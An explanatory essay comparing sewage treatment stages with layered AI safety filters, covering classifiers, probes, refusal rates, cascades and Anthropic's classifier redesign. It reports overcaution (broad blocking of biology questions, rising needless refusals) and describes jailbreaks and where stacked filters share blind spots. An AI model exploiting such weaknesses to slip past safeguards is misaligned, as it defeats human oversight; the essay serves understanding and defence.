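# Wastewater treatment in stages as a model for layered safety filters on AI outputs: where the comparison holds and where it fails

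## The stages of sewage treatment and the layers of AI filtering

Sewage treatment removes pollutants from used water before it returns to a river, the sea or a field. No single process removes every pollutant, so a plant sends the water through several in sequence, each suited to a different type. Engineers call each process a stage and the full sequence a treatment train. The water entering a stage or plant is its influent, the water leaving is its effluent, and the pollutant still in the effluent is the residue.

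Developers of large AI models protect them in a similar way. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and surround it with filters, automatic checks that can block, replace or escalate material. Filters miss some harmful material, so developers stack several, and one catches part of what another missed. Each filter in the stack corresponds to a stage in a treatment plant.

### A litre of sewage

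Municipal sewage is 99.9% water. A litre of medium-strength sewage contains about 700 mg of solids, 500 mg dissolved and 200 mg as particles, according to *Wastewater characteristics and effluent quality parameters*, a chapter in an irrigation manual from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The particles are called suspended solids, and their concentration is the first of the two measures that engineers use most. To find it, a laboratory passes a sample through a membrane with pores of 0.45 micrometres, dries the residue at 105 °C and weighs it.

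The second measure is biochemical oxygen demand, or BOD5. The laboratory measures the dissolved oxygen in a sample, keeps the sample in the dark at 20 °C for five days, and measures again. The drop is the oxygen that microbes used while feeding on the organic matter. Both procedures are reference methods in the European Union's 2024 directive on urban wastewater. BOD5 indicates how much harm the waste would do in a river, where the same microbes would take oxygen that fish need, but it doesn't identify any substance in the waste. A litre of medium-strength sewage has a BOD5 of 200 mg, while a litre of clean fresh water at 20 °C holds only about 9 mg of oxygen, so one litre of sewage could use up the oxygen in more than twenty litres of river water.

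At the plant, the litre of sewage first passes through coarse screens, which catch large debris, and often through a grit chamber, where the water moves slowly enough for sand to settle but too fast for most organic particles to do so. These preliminary steps mainly protect the equipment downstream.

In primary treatment, solids settle out of the water over two or three hours in a tank three to five metres deep. Rakes scrape sludge from the floor and skimmers take grease off the top, but dissolved matter stays in the water. According to the FAO, this stage removes 50 to 70% of the suspended solids and 25 to 50% of the oxygen demand (BOD5), leaving 60 to 100 mg of particles and 100 to 150 mg of oxygen demand in each litre. In Californian data published in 1987, the plant at Davis was within those ranges, removing 61% of the solids and 35% of the oxygen demand. San Diego's plant removed 27%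 of the oxygen demand but only 45.5% of the solids, which is below the FAO range.

Secondary treatment uses microbes to digest that dissolved matter. In the activated sludge process, one of several designs, the plant blows air for three to eight hours through a tank dense with bacteria, then lets the bacteria settle out in a second tank. Primary and secondary treatment together typically remove 85% of both BOD5 and suspended solids, leaving about 30 mg of each per litre. They remove very little nitrogen, phosphorus or dissolved minerals, and only some of the heavy metals. A removal percentage therefore applies only to a particular pollutant at a particular stage.

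Treatment after this is usually called tertiary or advanced, and a plant chooses it according to what is still in the water. Sand filters strain out remaining particles. Activated carbon adsorbs dissolved organic molecules, holding them on its surface. Chlorine, ozone or ultraviolet light disinfects the water. A common dose of chlorine is 5 to 15 mg per litre with about 30 minutes of contact, though some irrigation uses require as much as 120 minutes. The order of the steps matters because an earlier stage can determine how well a later one works. Engineers believe that suspended particles hinder the disinfection of viruses, so the sequence that American authorities often specify puts chemical coagulation, further settling and filtration between biological treatment and disinfection.

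The European directive defines the stages of treatment more narrowly than engineers do. Primary treatment must cut BOD5 by at least 20% and suspended solids by at least 50%. Secondary treatment generally means biological treatment, tertiary treatment means reducing nitrogen or phosphorus, and quaternary treatment means reducing micropollutants such as drug residues, for which the directive requires 80% removal. A plant can meet the BOD5 requirement either by discharging no more than 25 mg per litre or by achieving a minimum percentage reduction, which the directive sets at 70 to 90%. The litre above, with 30 mg left after an 85% reduction, exceeds the concentration limit but could still comply through the percentage reduction.

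### A request to an AI model

Suppose a user pastes some code into GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, and asks whether it has a security flaw. Both a maintainer who wants to repair the program and someone planning to break into it would ask this. OpenAI judged Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers in the system around it, and detection that runs offline, after the fact.

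An input check examines a request before the model begins to answer. The simplest kind compares the request with a fixed list. OpenAI (2025) names blocklists and hash-matching among its guardrails. Hash-matching software computes a short fingerprint of a file and looks for it among the fingerprints of known prohibited files. A list catches only what is already on it, so developers also use classifiers, smaller models that learn from examples to sort allowed material from disallowed. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an OpenAI image generator, describes text classifiers that can refuse a request before any image exists, other classifiers that check pictures the user supplies, and a final step that analyses the finished image before the user sees it.

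If the request reaches the model, the model may decline it. Unlike the other layers, this trained refusal belongs to the same network that would write the harmful answer. Developers test it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a broader range of questions from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so two people can ask about the same code and get different answers.

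A probe is a small classifier that runs while a language model processes text. Its input is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network produces as it computes, and it estimates from them whether the model is handling forbidden content. Probes add little computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. OpenAI added classifiers of this type, aimed at cyber abuse, with GPT-5.6.

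The next layer checks the text of the answer. A guard model is a separate language model that judges prompts or answers against a safety policy, and ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses a reasoning model for this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a related design. It starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden classes of content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many artificial prompts and answers for every class, and the researchers add variants in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. They use this material to train one classifier for inputs and one for outputs.

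Astra can also run programs and use tools, so OpenAI uses further classifiers to check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised steps. These classifiers can halt a task. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may then have to review the action before work continues, but a task sent through the API just stops.

The last layer acts on accounts, after the answers have gone out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this can still help against biological weapons because a person without expertise would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The company is therefore less worried about one answer that gets past one layer than about a long series of them. If this is right, refusals, blocks and bans together can stop a project even when individual answers get through. The argument is weaker for harms that require only one answer.

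### Misses and false alarms

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Anthropic measured both for the classifiers just described. Its researchers sent 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers, and compared refusals on a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

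| Material | Number | Got through | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, model alone | 10,000 | 8,600 | 1,400 | miss rate 86% |
| Jailbreak prompts, model with classifiers | 10,000 | 440 | 9,560 | miss rate 4.4% |
| Ordinary conversations, counting only refusals that the classifiers added | 5,000 | 4,981 | 19 | false-positive rate 0.38% |

The 86% figure is a poor guide to everyday use, since the prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known. The 19 extra refusals were too few to distinguish from chance. The classifiers also increased the amount of computation needed by 23.7%.

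The two rates have different denominators, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, then at the rates in the table the protected model stops about 96 of them. The classifiers also stop 0.38% of the other 999,900, which is about 3,800 harmless conversations, or roughly forty for each harmful one stopped. The proportion of harmful conversations in this example is invented, but whenever it is low, false alarms will far outnumber catches.

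Developers can usually lower a filter's miss rate by making it block more, but this raises the false-positive rate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately made this trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5. It initially blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were nearly certain to be innocent, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a precise classifier would take weeks or months more. It sent flagged requests to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so users received a weaker answer instead of a refusal. In August 2026 a retrained classifier reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it, even when they come from professionals.

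Trained refusals show the same tension. In OpenAI's biology tests, which were run without the model's filters, Astra failed to respond safely to 0.2% of severe prompts, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it needlessly refused 2.2% of benign prompts, up from 1.1%. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff on questions about biological weapons, but it is less obviously a good one on questions about homework or blood tests.

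### Removal in powers of ten

Percentages become awkward when removal is nearly complete. A stage that removes 99% of the bacteria and one that removes 99.99% sound alike, yet the first leaves a hundred times as many behind. Engineers therefore count the removal of microbes as a log reduction, the logarithm to base ten of the amount going in divided by the amount coming out. FAO gives 7,000 *Salmonella* bacteria as a possible content of a litre of raw sewage. For that litre:

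7,000 in ÷ 700 out = 10, and log₁₀ 10 = 1, so 1 log means 90% removed.

7,000 in ÷ 7 out = 1,000, and log₁₀ 1,000 = 3, so 3 logs mean 99.9% removed.

On a log scale, the reductions from successive stages add up. If one stage passes a tenth of the bacteria that reach it (1 log) and the next passes a hundredth (2 logs), a thousandth survive both (3 logs). Regulators add reductions this way when they credit a plant for its whole treatment train.

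The log reduction formula also applies to measures other than bacteria counts. The 85% reduction in oxygen demand after secondary treatment is 0.8 log. In Anthropic's test, the model alone achieved 0.07 log against the jailbreak prompts, and adding the classifiers cut the number of successes from 8,600 to 440, a further 1.29 logs. Together, the model and classifiers stopped over 95% of attacks, a total reduction of 1.36 logs.

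The two figures can be added here because the 1.29 logs compare the model with classifiers to the model alone on the same prompts, so they measure what the classifiers contributed beyond the model's own refusals. If Anthropic had tested the classifiers on different prompts, or without the model, the sum might not have matched the performance of the two together.

### Slices of cheese and the testing of analogies

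Safety engineers have a standard way to picture layered protection, the "Swiss cheese" model made famous by the psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this model to AI safety methods and uses a short calculation to show how much depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection. On the log scale, this is the difference between a 10-log and a 1-log reduction.

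Developers are aware of the problem. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", according to the system card. Only measurement can show whether separate training achieves that.

The Swiss cheese model makes the danger of shared holes easy to see, but its slices can only stop a hazard or let it through unchanged. It leaves out that a sewage works also alters what passes through it, accumulates waste, and has operators who can measure how well it is working today. Engineers have decades of practice with these features, which are the reason for trying the more elaborate comparison.

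A more detailed analogy can mislead in more ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two systems and infers a further similarity. The accepted similarities alone don't justify that inference. Sewage works and AI stacks both treat their material in sequence, but that doesn't mean AI stacks share every other property of sewage works, such as their smell.

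In the 1960s the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the properties compared in an analogy into three groups. Her example was the theory that a gas is like a crowd of billiard balls. The properties of the balls that gas molecules are known to share, such as motion and impact, form the positive analogy. Those that the molecules are known to lack, such as colour, form the negative analogy. The properties not yet settled form the neutral analogy, which gives the model its scientific value because each of them suggests something to test. Hesse added that a conclusion can be carried over from one system to the other only if the same kind of cause connects it with the shared property in both systems, and the known differences leave that connection intact.

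In both systems, the stages are imperfect and remove different things, and what remains after one stage can become the input to another. One difference is that sewage is already polluted when it reaches the plant, while a harmful answer may not exist until the model writes it, after the input check. Users can also rephrase a question after a refusal, but bacteria do not deliberately change to get past treatment.

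Whether log reductions can be added across AI filters is unsettled. The case for adding them in a treatment plant is that gravity, digestion and chlorine act on a microbe in different ways, so surviving one need not help it much against the next, at least once the particles that shelter it are gone. Despite their apparent differences, input checks, probes and guard models are all statistical models trained on examples, often of the same kinds of attack, so a prompt that resembles none of those examples could get past all of them.

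## What a stage does with what it catches

A settling tank that removes 60% of the solids from sewage keeps them as sludge on its floor. Bacteria turn dissolved sugar into carbon dioxide, water and more bacteria. A filter that blocks a question to an AI model neither keeps the question nor converts it into something else, and the person who asked still has it.

Settling separates a pollutant by moving it from one place to another, while digestion converts it into a different substance. Most AI filters only decide whether to block a whole prompt or answer, and remove nothing from it. These differences determine what an operator can check afterwards and what new problems the stage can cause.

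### Separation and the mass balance

Solids don't vanish in a settling tank, so an operator can check the tank by adding up, which engineers call a mass balance. Whatever enters must leave in the water, leave in the sludge or build up inside. Take a plant that receives 10,000 cubic metres a day of the medium-strength sewage described earlier, with 200 g of particles in each cubic metre, and suppose that its primary tank removes 60% of them:

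Solids entering: 10,000 × 200 g = 2,000 kg a day

Solids leaving in the water: 10,000 × 80 g = 800 kg a day

Solids leaving as sludge: 2,000 − 800 = 1,200 kg a day

The expected 1,200 kg a day works out to 120 g of sludge per cubic metre of sewage, within the usual range of 110 to 170 g. If the rakes bring up only 900 kg a day, the other 300 kg is either building up in the tank or leaving in the water, where poor sampling has missed it. The operator can tell that something is wrong without having predicted the fault.

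Plants have to dispose of the sludge, and some of it goes to farms. *Occurrence of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) and their precursors in biosolids* warns that this sludge may hold high concentrations of unknown PFAS precursors. PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in food packaging, cosmetics and firefighting foam, and precursors are compounds that can turn into the most persistent PFAS. A plant can therefore move a pollutant from its water to farmland.

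Blocklists and hash-matching are the AI filters most like a coarse screen. They need little compute and can run early, which leaves less work for the checks that need more. But a screen sorts by size, so unlike a hash list it can stop something that nobody has seen before. A keyword rule is closer to a screen because it sorts by one crude property. A rule against every message containing the word "mustard" would block questions about mustard gas, but also many harmless questions about salad dressing.

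A developer can't use a mass balance to work out how much harm the filters missed, because the harm going in need not equal the harm caught plus the harm coming out. The same paragraph about a toxin can help a doctor or a poisoner, a reader can copy one answer a thousand times, and a blocked user may give up or go to a library. A developer can do the subtraction for prompts, since if a million arrive and the filters block 4,000, then 996,000 went through. But that count would be right even if every decision to block or allow a prompt was wrong.

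Water engineers use something like blocking upstream of the plant. A sewage works can't return sewage to its source, but a city can limit what factories put into the sewer. The National Research Council's *Ensuring Water Quality in Water Reclamation* (2012) counts this source control as a preventive barrier. A factory that loses its permit still has its waste, much as a blocked user still has the question, but inspectors know where to find the factory.

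### Conversion by microbes

In the aerated tank of an activated sludge plant, bacteria live with protozoa in small clumps called flocs. The bacteria use oxygen to turn some of the organic matter into carbon dioxide and build some of it into new cells. The flocs then settle in a second tank. Pumps return some of them to the first tank, and the plant discards the surplus, typically 70 to 100 g of dry solids per cubic metre of sewage. The plant thus separates part of the dissolved matter from the water by first converting it into solid bacteria.

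The return pipe is necessary because the water stays in the tank for hours and the microbes need longer to multiply. Engineers usually describe their growth with an equation that the French biochemist Jacques Monod proposed in the 1940s:

μ = μmax × S ÷ (Ks + S)

μ is the growth rate per day, S is the concentration of the food that limits growth, and μmax is the fastest rate at which the microbes can grow. Ks is the food concentration at which they grow at half that rate. The equation is empirical, meaning that it fits observed growth but isn't derived from the chemistry of the cell. It also gives the rate at which the microbes remove food, which is μX ÷ Y, where X is the concentration of microbes and Y is the mass of new microbes produced per unit of food.

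Microbes also leave the tank, mostly in the surplus sludge. If they stay for an average of θ days, the population loses 1/θ of itself per day, and it holds steady only when μ equals 1/θ. When even the fastest possible growth is slower than the loss, the population shrinks until the stage stops working, a failure engineers call washout.

Nitrifying bacteria, which convert ammonia to nitrate, are prone to washout because they grow slowly. Suppose they have a maximum growth rate (μmax) of 0.30 per day and a half-saturation constant (Ks) of 1 mg per litre, and the incoming water contains 35 mg of ammonia per litre. If none die, they can grow at no more than 0.30 × 35 ÷ 36, or 0.292 per day.

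| Average stay of the microbes | Loss rate per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 0.125 | ammonia falls to 0.7 mg per litre |
| 4.5 days | 0.222 | ammonia falls to 2.9 mg per litre |
| 3 days | 0.333 | washout: the population halves about every 17 days |
| 8 hours, with no return of sludge | 3 | washout: the population halves about every 6 hours |

The growth figures are invented, but the 35 mg of ammonia and the stays of 8 and 4.5 days come from a plant at Brainerd, Minnesota. Johnston, LaPara and Behrens (2019) followed the plant for 55 weeks in *Composition and Dynamics of the Activated Sludge Microbiome during Seasonal Nitrification Failure*. The shorter stay occurred when heavy summer rain pushed more water through the tanks. Published values of μmax for nitrifying bacteria differ by a factor of five, so designers either allow a generous margin or measure growth at their own site.

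### Partial answers as conversion

The nearest thing to digestion in an AI system is a model that gives only the harmless part of an answer. OpenAI calls this a safe completion and trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to produce them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse. Given two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks, o3 answered one in full and refused the other. GPT-5 withheld the details o3 had supplied, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

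The training has two steps. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second, it produces answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.10. A general explanation that scores 0.5 and 1 earns 0.50, so training favours it. Helpfulness can include pointing the user to a safer way of reaching the same goal.

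Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training, safe completions made responses to ambiguous requests safer. On malicious requests, the responses that stayed within policy scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, largely because a bare refusal gets the lowest score. Human reviewers, who judged responses to 2,000 prompts without a policy document, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse.

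On 620 biology prompts, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so safe completions may explain only part of the gap, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction. What remains after biological treatment is likewise weaker than what went in. A miss rate doesn't measure this kind of improvement because it counts every item as either stopped or missed.

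The match is still imperfect, because bacteria need something to digest, and with a safe completion there is usually no harmful draft to clean up. The model writes a milder answer from the start. A filter that edited finished answers would be a closer match. Other methods act while the model is writing. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), SafeSteer adjusts the model's activations to push its answer towards safe content. ALTSTEER keeps the refusal and is designed to make it more explanatory and constructive.

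### How one stage prepares the water for another

Narrow classifiers, such as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI use for biology and cyber abuse, correspond to the polishing stages at the end of a treatment train, like ultraviolet disinfection. Light with a wavelength of 250 to 270 nanometres damages the genetic material of microbes so that they can't reproduce, and low-pressure lamps need only 20 to 30 seconds to do this. The microbes stay in the water, and so does nearly everything else. A classifier, however, usually blocks an entire ten-paragraph answer if it finds one forbidden paragraph.

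Ultraviolet disinfection also depends heavily on the stages before it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Wastewater Technology Fact Sheet Ultraviolet Disinfection* (1999) explains that suspended solids absorb the light and shield the bacteria embedded in them. Low-pressure lamps lose effectiveness when a litre contains more than 30 mg of solids, which is about what primary and secondary treatment leave behind, so a plant that relies on those two stages has little margin. Solids also increase the amount of chlorine a plant has to add (EPA, 2015). A fault in the settling tank can therefore make disinfection less effective even when the disinfection equipment is working perfectly.

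AI filters mostly do not help each other like this. A classifier typically judges each prompt or conversation separately, so blocking one doesn't make the next easier to judge. Early filtering can even make a later filter look worse. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the classifiers raised roughly forty false alarms for each harmful conversation stopped. If another filter had already removed 90 of the 100, the same classifiers would stop nine or ten and still raise about 3,800 false alarms, or about 400 for each one stopped. The harmful conversations that remain may also be the hardest to recognise.

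A filter has to change an item to prepare it for another filter. Software that extracts the text from a scanned page, or translates it into a language the classifier handles better, helps the classifier roughly as settling helps the lamp. It removes an obstacle to detection but blocks nothing itself. It can also introduce errors, in which case the classifier evaluates a document that the user never sent.

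### By-products

A stage that converts what it catches can produce something worse. When a plant adds chlorine to treated sewage, the chlorine reacts with ammonium to form chloramines. These can react with nitrogen-containing organic compounds to form N-nitrosodimethylamine, or NDMA, which probably causes cancer in humans. According to *Role of Carbonyl Compounds for N-Nitrosamine Formation during Nitrosation*, drinking water with 0.7 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of NDMA per litre carries a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Chloroform, a more familiar by-product, carries the same risk at 6,000 nanograms per litre. The World Health Organization's guideline for NDMA in drinking water is 100 nanograms per litre.

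How much NDMA forms depends on what earlier stages have left in the water. *Removal Characteristics of N-Nitrosamines and Their Precursors by Pilot-Scale Integrated Membrane Systems* reports that water leaving secondary treatment at three plants had the potential to form 67 to 482 nanograms of NDMA per litre. The amount that actually forms also depends on the disinfectant dose and the contact time. Some precursors come from the treatment itself. *Factors affecting N-nitrosodimethylamine formation from poly(diallyldimethyl-ammonium chloride) degradation during chloramination* examines a polymer that operators add to make particles clump together and settle. The polymer can break down to form NDMA when it meets chloramines at the disinfection stage.

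The order of the steps also matters. *Minimizing N-Nitrosodimethylamine Formation During Disinfection of Blended Seawater and Wastewater Effluent* compared disinfection before and after the seawater and wastewater were blended. Chlorinating the wastewater before blending produced the most NDMA. In real water samples, blending first and disinfecting afterwards produced about 2.5 times less. Chlorinating the seawater before adding the wastewater produced the least.

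PFAS show the same effect in biological treatment. Kim, Xin and colleagues (2024) sampled nine American plants before and after the activated sludge stage in *Occurrence, Fate, and Removal of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*. The concentration of perfluorocarboxylic acids, a particularly persistent group of PFAS, rose at all nine. *An investigation into per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* reports a similar rise at 19 Australian plants, including for perfluorohexanoic acid (PFHxA), one of these acids.

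| Substances measured | Before treatment, ng per litre | After treatment, ng per litre |
|---|---|---|
| Perfluorocarboxylic acids, nine American plants (range) | 23.5–55.9 | 40.9–85.8, after activated sludge |
| Sum of 21 PFAS, 19 Australian plants (mean) | 76 | 140, in final effluent |
| PFHxA, 19 Australian plants (mean) | 11 | 28, in final effluent |

The Australian log reduction for the 21 PFAS together is log₁₀ (76 ÷ 140), or −0.27. It is negative because more PFAS came out than went in.

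The likely explanation is that microbes break precursors down until only the part with carbon–fluorine bonds remains. *Occurrence and Treatment Technologies of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in Electroplating Wastewater* cites a review that found no enzyme proven to break those bonds efficiently in fully fluorinated compounds under realistic conditions. Standard tests miss many precursors, so the acids can appear to have no source. Kim and colleagues therefore treated some samples with a strong oxidant that turns hidden precursors into acids a laboratory can measure. Across eight plants, short-chain acids rose most in activated sludge where the hidden precursors fell most (R² = 0.75), as expected if the precursors were turning into the acids.

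Incoming sewage also varies from hour to hour, so an effluent sample may not come from the same water as the influent sample. *Presence of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in Domestic Wastewater* found PFAS concentrations 3 to 19 times higher after treatment at one septic system, and suggests that changes in what residents sent down the drain contributed. This objection applies less to the American result, because seven of the nine plants supplied samples collected over 24 hours and because precursors fell as the acids rose. More advanced stages removed few of the acids, even at a plant with activated carbon and ozone.

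A plant that measured only oxygen demand or live bacteria would have recorded all of this as successful treatment. The same problem arises with rewritten AI answers, whose by-products might be factual errors, misleading omissions or bad advice. Yuan and colleagues graded answers on whether they broke policy, how useful they seemed and how severe any harm would be. Their helpfulness scale rewards clear, detailed guidance on the user's question but doesn't separately test whether the guidance is true, so a safe, helpful-sounding answer could have scored well even if it was wrong.

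The researchers found one drawback to conversion in the controlled comparison. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the model trained on safe completions broke policy slightly more often than the one trained to refuse, though they judged the extra failures likely to be less severe. A model that tries to give part of an answer can give too much, which can't happen with a bare refusal.

Anthropic's decision to send flagged biology questions to the weaker Opus 5 could have a similar drawback, since a less capable model will probably make more mistakes on them. A direct test would put harmless questions with known answers to a system with and without the rewriting or diversion, then count each version's errors and omissions. The questions would need to resemble dangerous ones, because those are the questions on which the two versions would differ.

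### A stage that grows on its feed

Engineers design a settling tank and can say what each part is for, but nobody designs the microbial community in an aeration tank. Operators set the air supply and the retention time, sewage supplies the food, and the microbes that grow well under those conditions take over. Developers train a classifier in a broadly similar way. They choose the examples and the training objective, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the classifier does well on the examples. In both cases, nobody specifies how the finished stage will handle each input.

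The Brainerd study illustrates how little an operator may know about such a stage. DNA sequencing found 1,984 types of microbe over the year, only 114 of which were always present in all three tanks. Known nitrifying bacteria made up about 1% of the community. As the water cooled in the winter of 2015–16, average ammonia in the effluent rose from 0.43 mg per litre in December to 4.48 mg in January. Ammonia removal at this plant often doesn't recover until May or June. The stage's other functions continued through the winter, with no significant seasonal change in oxygen demand, phosphate or suspended solids.

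The genes that mark ammonia-oxidising microbes stayed at roughly the same level all year, which counts against washout, the obvious explanation. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the nitrifying bacteria may have worked more slowly in the cold, or that other species whose numbers did change were affecting them. One candidate is a type of bacterium that made up more than 7% of the community but that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Similarly, people who train classifiers can see that performance has dropped on one kind of input without being able to identify the part responsible.

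The first difference between the bacteria and a classifier is selection. The bacteria multiply by digesting sewage, so their survival is closely linked to removing the pollutant. A classifier in use does not benefit from correct decisions, and its developer chose what counted as correct in training. The microbial stage also has the Monod equation, which gives an operator a minimum retention time to aim for, although the equation's inputs are uncertain. There is no comparably simple formula for how many examples of a new kind of harm a classifier needs.

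A microbial community in operation changes whenever the temperature or feed does, and toxic waste can poison it. A deployed classifier usually stays fixed until its developer updates it, so its performance changes mainly because users send it different inputs. The developer can keep an exact copy of the old version and restore it if an update goes badly, whereas the operators at Brainerd have to wait for spring. The microbial comparison therefore fits a classifier in training much better than one in service.

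## Which material passes through which stage

A stage can only act on what reaches it. In an ordinary treatment train, all the water goes through every stage because each one empties into the next. AI developers can choose which material each filter checks. Running a second classifier takes more computation, and they can avoid most of it by running that classifier only on material flagged by a filter that uses less. But this changes which errors the combined filters make.

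### Two filters connected in two ways

Suppose that two filters each catch 95% of harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Assuming independence makes real filters look better than they are.

In serial blocking, every item meets both filters and either can block it. A harmful item gets through only if both filters miss it, and a harmless item only if neither flags it:

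Harmful items let through: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Harmless items blocked: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or 1.99%

In an escalation cascade, the first filter blocks nothing. It sends the items it flags to the second filter, which decides, and everything else goes straight through. The cascade therefore blocks an item only if both filters flag it:

Harmful items let through: 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975, or 9.75%

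Harmless items blocked: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Serial blocking multiplies the miss rates and roughly adds the false-positive rates. A cascade does the reverse. For the earlier example of a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the expected numbers are:

| Arrangement | Harmful conversations let through | Harmless conversations blocked | Conversations the second filter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
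| One filter alone | 5 | 9,999 | none |
| Serial blocking | 0.25 | 19,898 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalation cascade | 9.75 | 100 | 10,094 |

Adding the second filter as a cascade nearly doubles the harm that gets through. One filter achieves a 1.3-log reduction, serial blocking achieves 2.6, and the cascade achieves only 1.0.

The first filter also limits how much harm a cascade can catch. Harmful items that it fails to flag never reach the second filter, so even with a perfect second filter, the cascade would miss 5% of the harm. The remedy is to make the first filter flag many more items. If it flagged 99.5% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, the cascade would let through 5.5% of the harm and wrongly block 0.1% of harmless items. It would catch almost as much harm as the second filter alone, with a tenth of the false alarms, and the second filter would have to check only about a tenth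 as many items. Blocking 10% of harmless items would be intolerable, but users never notice a false alarm that the second filter dismisses.

### How Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers

The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 used serial blocking, since either the input or the output classifier could stop an exchange. Anthropic tested them that February in a week-long public trial with eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 participants who got past at least one question, four got detailed answers to all eight. The company judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across most or all of the questions.

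Later tests exposed a more general weakness. Each classifier read only one side of the conversation, but some exchanges look harmful only when both sides are read together. A second stage does little to catch these exchanges if both stages read only one side.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a redesign, Constitutional Classifiers++. Its first change was to replace the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt still in context. This classifier had to be a fairly large language model for the whole exchange, whereas the old output classifier was smaller, so compute use rose by 50%.

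The second change was a cascade. A new first-stage classifier, about a third the size and cost of the second, checked every exchange and escalated about 10% of them to the second. Anthropic used the looser threshold described above, which flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut costs to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's. If running the second classifier on every exchange costs 1 unit, the first stage costs 0.33 and the second, on a tenth of the traffic, costs 0.10, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's cost.

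The third change was to use a probe in the first stage, which adds almost no computation. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the probe multiplies the protected model's activations by learned weights and adds up the products. The sum is a logit, a score where zero means even odds of harm and higher values mean harm is more likely. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

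It is hard to train a probe to check an answer still in progress because the label covers the whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that paragraph as harmless. Anthropic's method gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the harmless opening has little effect. It also averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm.

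Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people whose attempts were not used in training. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a rate nearly as low as the larger external classifier's. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, but that matters less in a first stage that only sends what it flags on for further checking.

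In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the external classifier. A weighted sum then decides:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the system blocks any sum above zero, a mildly suspicious probe score of 2 and a reassuring classifier score of −3 give 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so it releases the answer. With a probe score of 4, the sum would be 0.85 and the system would block the answer. In the simple cascade, the second filter could clear an exchange however strong the first filter's evidence was. Here strong evidence from the probe still counts, because the probe's errors overlap less with the external classifier's than a second external classifier's would. The cap remains, though, because an exchange that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the classifier.

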